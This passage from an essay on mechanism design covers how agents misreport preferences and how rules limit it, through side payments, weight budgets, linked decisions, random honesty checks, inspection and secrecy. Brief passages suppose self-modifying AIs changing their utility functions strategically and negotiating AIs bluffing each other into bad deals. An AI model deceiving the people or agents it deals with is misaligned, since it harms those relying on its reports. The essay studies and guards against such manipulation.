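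*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* takes a more favourable view of money. In its main example, with details added in the discussion, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can sell for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents. If Bob instead sells all the tokens and gives Alice half the billion dollars, she gets $500 million and he has as much as before. The essay argues that such payments let us compare people's values, since Alice can sell Bob a token at a price they will both gladly accept. One reader objected that an equal split gives no weight to Bob's better exchange rate. Another thought that utilities would remain private and incomparable whatever people paid.

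Side payments alone don't prevent lying. If Bob falsely claims he can sell the tokens for only $1 million each, he owes Alice $50 million and keeps $950 million.

For groups that can't use money, the essay suggests rewarding members with weight in the group's joint utility function. It builds on Andrew Critch's work on an AI that serves several people with different beliefs and gives more weight to those who predict better. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent while the other thinks it is 40 per cent. If it rains, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. If it stays dry, they become 1/4 and 3/4. This rule assumes that the AI knows what they believe. If the first person could misstate their belief, they would maximise their expected weight by saying 84 per cent, though they would gain less than 0.001.

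An agent could similarly give up some of its weight in later decisions to get A today. But an agent that cares only about today's decision would give up any amount of weight, so losing weight wouldn't deter it from lying. Weight is also relative, so an agent gains whenever another agent gives some up. Suppose agents 1 and 2 make their VCG payments in weight. If agent 1 reports 100, 41, 20, 0, M still wins, by 121 to 120, and agent 1 still gives up 20. But agent 2 now gives up 59 instead of 20, so agent 1 has more influence over the next decision than if it had been honest. If the payments were in money, agent 1 would have no reason to care how much agent 2 paid.

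### Putting the lie into the rule

In an online discussion of how self-modifying AIs should bargain, one participant thought it would be easy to stop them from changing their utility functions strategically. The designer works out how each player would want to change its utility function under the original rule, applies that rule to the changed functions, and makes the result the official outcome. The players then have no reason to make the changes themselves. The new rule may lack some of the original's attractive properties, but the original would also have lacked them in practice if the players were going to change their utility functions anyway.

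This is close to the revelation principle, a basic result about designing rules for strategic agents. If a rule has an equilibrium in which agents lie, another rule reaches the same outcomes in an equilibrium where they are honest. In *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, Othman and Sandholm explain the proof by giving each agent a "strategy formulator", which takes the agent's true preferences and submits the best lie on its behalf.

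Suppose agents 1 and 2 can either report honestly or flatten their reports by giving everything but their favourite a 0. Each does best by flattening, whatever the other does. The new rule takes their honest reports, flattens them and tosses a coin between A and B. Neither agent can gain by lying to it, but each gets 0.6 on average instead of the 0.8 they would get from M. With two agents, the new rule is random dictatorship.

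Another proposal would give each member of a group an AI with that member's utility function and let the AIs negotiate. If they failed to agree, a randomly chosen AI would get its way. A reader worried that someone who wanted 6 units of something might program their AI to want 12, then settle for 6 in return for concessions. Others replied that an AI that knew its owner's real wishes could bluff better than its owner could. Because the AI devises the strategy, its owner has no need to lie to it. But the AIs may still bluff each other into a bad deal.

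A second participant pointed out that the original suggestion can fail when an agent's best distortion depends on what the others do. In the election described earlier, 60 voters value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while 40 value Y at 1, Z at 0.2 and X at 0. Suppose the rule changes each score to 1 if it is above that voter's average and to 0 if it is below, which is the best lie for a voter who knows nothing about the others. If everyone reports honestly, Y wins by 100 to 60. But if the 60 know the other side's preferences, they can all claim to value Y at 0.3. The rule then changes their score for Y to 0, and X wins by 60 to 40.

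So if a lie was best only given certain beliefs, honesty under the new rule is best only given those beliefs. If the new rule respects unanimity, Hylland's theorem still applies, so honesty can't always be best unless the rule is a random dictatorship.

Othman and Sandholm ask whether a designer might do better with a rule that agents can manipulate, since agents may fail to find the best lie. In their example, a manager may want a team of friends, want a team without friends, or have no preference. A team without friends is worth 1 to a manager with no preference, and a team of friends is worth 2 to the personnel director. The best truthful rule gives this manager a team without friends, for a total value of 1. A manipulable rule gives the same manager a team of friends unless they submit a team with no friends in it, which can take an impractical amount of computation to find. The total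 is still 1 if the manager finds such a team, but rises to 2 if they don't.

Such cases are rare. Othman and Sandholm prove that if any agent has two or more possible sets of preferences that call for different lies, no rule can improve on its truthful counterpart every time an agent fails to find its best lie. They also warn that an agent that can't find its best lie may submit a bad guess instead of the truth. Most of the informed participants who misreported in Kube and Puppe's voting experiment submitted bad guesses.

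### Budgets over many decisions

If a group makes many decisions together, the designer can limit how often each agent claims to feel strongly. Suppose agent 1 wants option *a* on two decisions and agent 2 wants option *b* on both. Getting its way is worth 2 to agent 1 on the first decision and 1 on the second, and the reverse for agent 2. If the group settles each decision separately and asks the agents how much it matters to them, both will always say 2. The group can then only toss a coin each time, which gives each agent an expected total of 1.5. If the group instead asks each agent which decision matters more, agent 1 wins the first, agent 2 wins the second, and both get 2.

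*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) extends this to any number of decisions. In its example, an agent's value for *b* over *a* is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each decision, so the rule requires the agent to report each number on a quarter of the decisions. The group then treats the reports as true. An agent that expects the other's reports to look much the same on every decision would rather win where it cares more, so it reports 2 on the decisions where its value is 2.

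An agent's real values will rarely fit the budget exactly. On average, it must misstate its values on about 7 of 100 decisions or about 69 of 10,000, so the share of false reports falls from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium gives the agents the average utility the designer was aiming for, and the most any coalition could gain by deviating shrinks to zero. The method doesn't require money or comparisons between people.

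In a correction, *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) point out that agents may lie more often than the budget forces them to. Suppose someone must ask for Thai, Italian and burgers once each over three lunches, but wants Thai on the first two days and Italian on the third. Their first choice is always worth 10 to them. On the Thai days, Italian is worth 8 and burgers 0, and on the Italian day burgers are worth 6. If they get what they ask for, lying only once, by asking for burgers on a Thai day, gives them a total of 20, while lying twice, by asking for Italian on a Thai day and burgers on the Italian day, gives them 24.

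| Requests | False requests | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Thai, burgers, Italian | 1 | 20 |
| Thai, Italian, burgers | 2 | 24 |

The second lie reduces the loss from the first. Ball and colleagues show that the number of lies is at most the minimum multiplied by one less than the number of possible utility functions. With four possible functions, the limit is three times the minimum. The share of lies still shrinks towards zero.

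The theorem assumes that the decisions are independent copies of one another and that the designer knows how often each agent will hold each set of preferences. An agent who feels strongly about three quarters of the decisions would have to report a third of those as unimportant. The designer's target must also be efficient on average, or agents might gain by rearranging their reports.

The budget doesn't stop manipulation by an agent that knows which decisions will be close. In the earlier example with three issues, agent 1 won an extra issue by swapping two of its weights, which any budget of this kind allows.

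Researchers have also studied linking where other remedies fail. Guo and Horner observe that when society must repeatedly allocate perishable goods without money, it can get truthful information only by tying future allocations to present ones. *A note on linked bargaining* gives a more refined rule for bargaining between a buyer and a seller, with losses that shrink exponentially as the number of bargains grows.

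### Rare random checks

In a large electorate, the designer can keep almost any voting rule and occasionally replace it with a test of one voter's honesty. Núñez and Pivato compare this to random tax audits in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*. With a small probability q, the group ignores the usual rule, draws one voter and two outcomes at random, and chooses whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. A voter who misreported their preference between the two gets the one they like less.

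For rules that use utilities, the check can offer gambles. Suppose agent 1 values M at 0.8 but reports 0.3. If the check compares M with a gamble that gives A with probability 0.6 and D otherwise, agent 1 gets the gamble, which they value at 0.6, instead of M. If the checks use enough different gambles, honest voters reveal their utilities almost exactly.

Voters still have a reason to lie in the vote itself, but only if they might change the result. For the method to work, they must believe a near-tie is so unlikely that its probability times the number of voters approaches zero as the electorate grows. The designer can then keep reducing q while honesty remains the best choice for nearly every voter. The result will almost certainly be what the original rule would have given for honest votes or, if the rule uses utilities, for votes very close to honest ones.

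Whether real voters meet this condition depends on how sure they are of the result. Suppose a million people vote and q is 1 per cent, so each voter has a one in 100 million chance of facing a check. If a voter thinks each of the others independently has a 51 per cent chance of voting for X over Y, they expect X to lead by 20,000 votes, give or take about 1,000. A near-tie is then practically impossible, so the check matters more. But if the voter thinks the margin could be anything from a 10-point lead for X to a 10-point lead for Y, the chance of a near-tie is about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the chance of a check. A larger electorate wouldn't help, because both chances shrink in proportion to its size.

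Núñez and Pivato offer another condition for voters who have no idea who is ahead, perhaps because they expect others to copy one another. It requires the spread of possible margins to grow faster than the number of voters. No beliefs about a real election can satisfy it, because a margin can't exceed the number of voters.

In a small group, the checks would have to run most of the time. Suppose agent 2 is honest and every check offers the chosen agent either M or a gamble between A and D, with the chance of A drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. To make A win the vote, agent 1 must lower its reported value for M from 0.8 to just under 0.4. By doing so, it gains 0.2 if there is no check and loses about 0.08 on average if there is a check and the group draws agent 1. Agent 1 will be honest only if checks happen at least 83 per cent of the time.

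### Inspecting reports or hiding them

An inspector can check some claims directly, such as whether a bargainer has another offer or whether two entries belong to the same person. Utilities are harder to check because a false report can look like an ordinary set of preferences, as agent 1's report of 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 did when it made A win. An inspector would need other evidence of what agent 1 wants, such as choices it made when it had nothing to gain by lying.

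Penalties must also be large if inspectors miss most lies. Suppose they catch one lie in ten, and the group punishes a liar by choosing D, the worst outcome. Lying is then worth 0.9 to agent 1 on average, compared with 0.8 for honesty. To deter lying, inspectors would have to catch at least one lie in five, or the group would need a harsher penalty separate from the decision itself. Choosing D also punishes agent 2, who did nothing wrong. Inspection does not work against agents that have really changed their preferences, because their reports are true.

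The designer can instead keep agents from learning one another's preferences. Agents then do best by reporting honestly under some rules, such as variance normalisation when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. Under range normalisation, an uninformed agent does best by reporting 1 for every outcome it values above its average and 0 for the rest. This is still dishonest, but it is less selfish than what the agent would report if it knew the others' preferences. Agent 1 would report 1, 1, 0, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 0, and M would win.

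Secrecy is easiest to maintain for a single decision among strangers. Members of a group that meets weekly soon learn what the others want, and voters can read polls. Even so, hiding the votes themselves may help. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, informed participants told the profitable lie far less often when they couldn't see how the others had voted.

A designer could also hide the rule. One suggestion is to let people think they are taking part in a random dictatorship, then use their reports to choose a compromise. Agents 1 and 2 would have no reason to lie, and the group could choose M. But they would also have no reason to score M carefully, because only their favourites count in a random dictatorship. The designer could fix this by instead announcing a lottery like the one Ehlers and colleagues describe, under which an honest score for the middle outcome is strictly best. Either method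 works only while everyone believes the announcement. Both agents would know that the random dictatorship was a lie as soon as the group chose M, which neither ranked first. A false announcement of the lottery would take longer to detect, because that lottery sometimes picks the middle outcome.

### Accepting strategic reports

A designer can accept that agents will distort their reports and choose the rule that gives the best outcomes when they do. Abram Demski leans towards range normalisation over variance normalisation on these grounds, after hearing Quinn's objection that voters don't share beliefs about who will win.

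Two elections from earlier sections support this preference. In one, 100 voters all like Z best but think it has almost no chance of winning. Under range normalisation, strategic voters elect Z, which is worth 1 to everybody, but under variance normalisation they elect X, which is worth 0.33 on average.

The other is the election with 60 voters on one side and 40 on the other. If everyone thinks Z has almost no chance, strategic voters under range normalisation elect X, worth 0.6 on average, instead of Y, worth 0.94. Variance normalisation does no better. Suppose each voter gives Z a 1 per cent chance and splits the rest evenly between X and Y, while variance normalisation treats all three as equally likely. If everyone submits their best report, X wins again.

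Flattened scores contain less information about each voter, but in a large group this may not matter much. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that under certain statistical conditions, approval voting and range-normalised sums often find an outcome with the highest total utility or close to it, even when the data about individuals are very noisy. Suppose voters' utilities for X are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, their utilities for Y are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and everyone approves whatever they value above 0.5. Then 56 per cent approve X and 44 per cent approve Y, so X, which has the higher total utility, wins even though nobody reported how strong their preferences were.

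Approval ballots also treat honest and strategic voters more equally, which matters if a designer expects widespread flattening. Honest voters can't lose influence by scoring a candidate 0.7, because the ballot accepts only 0 or 1. Voters must still choose a threshold for approval, and those with better information will choose a better one. Quinn recommended 3-2-1 voting, in which voters rate each candidate good, OK or bad. Demski found it less useful for combining values, because it doesn't come with a theory of how to add up utility functions.

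Having many voters doesn't help when the people who care most are consistently in the minority. In the example of the chatbot and the Pell Grant, approval voting between the two answers would leave the grant out however many people voted.
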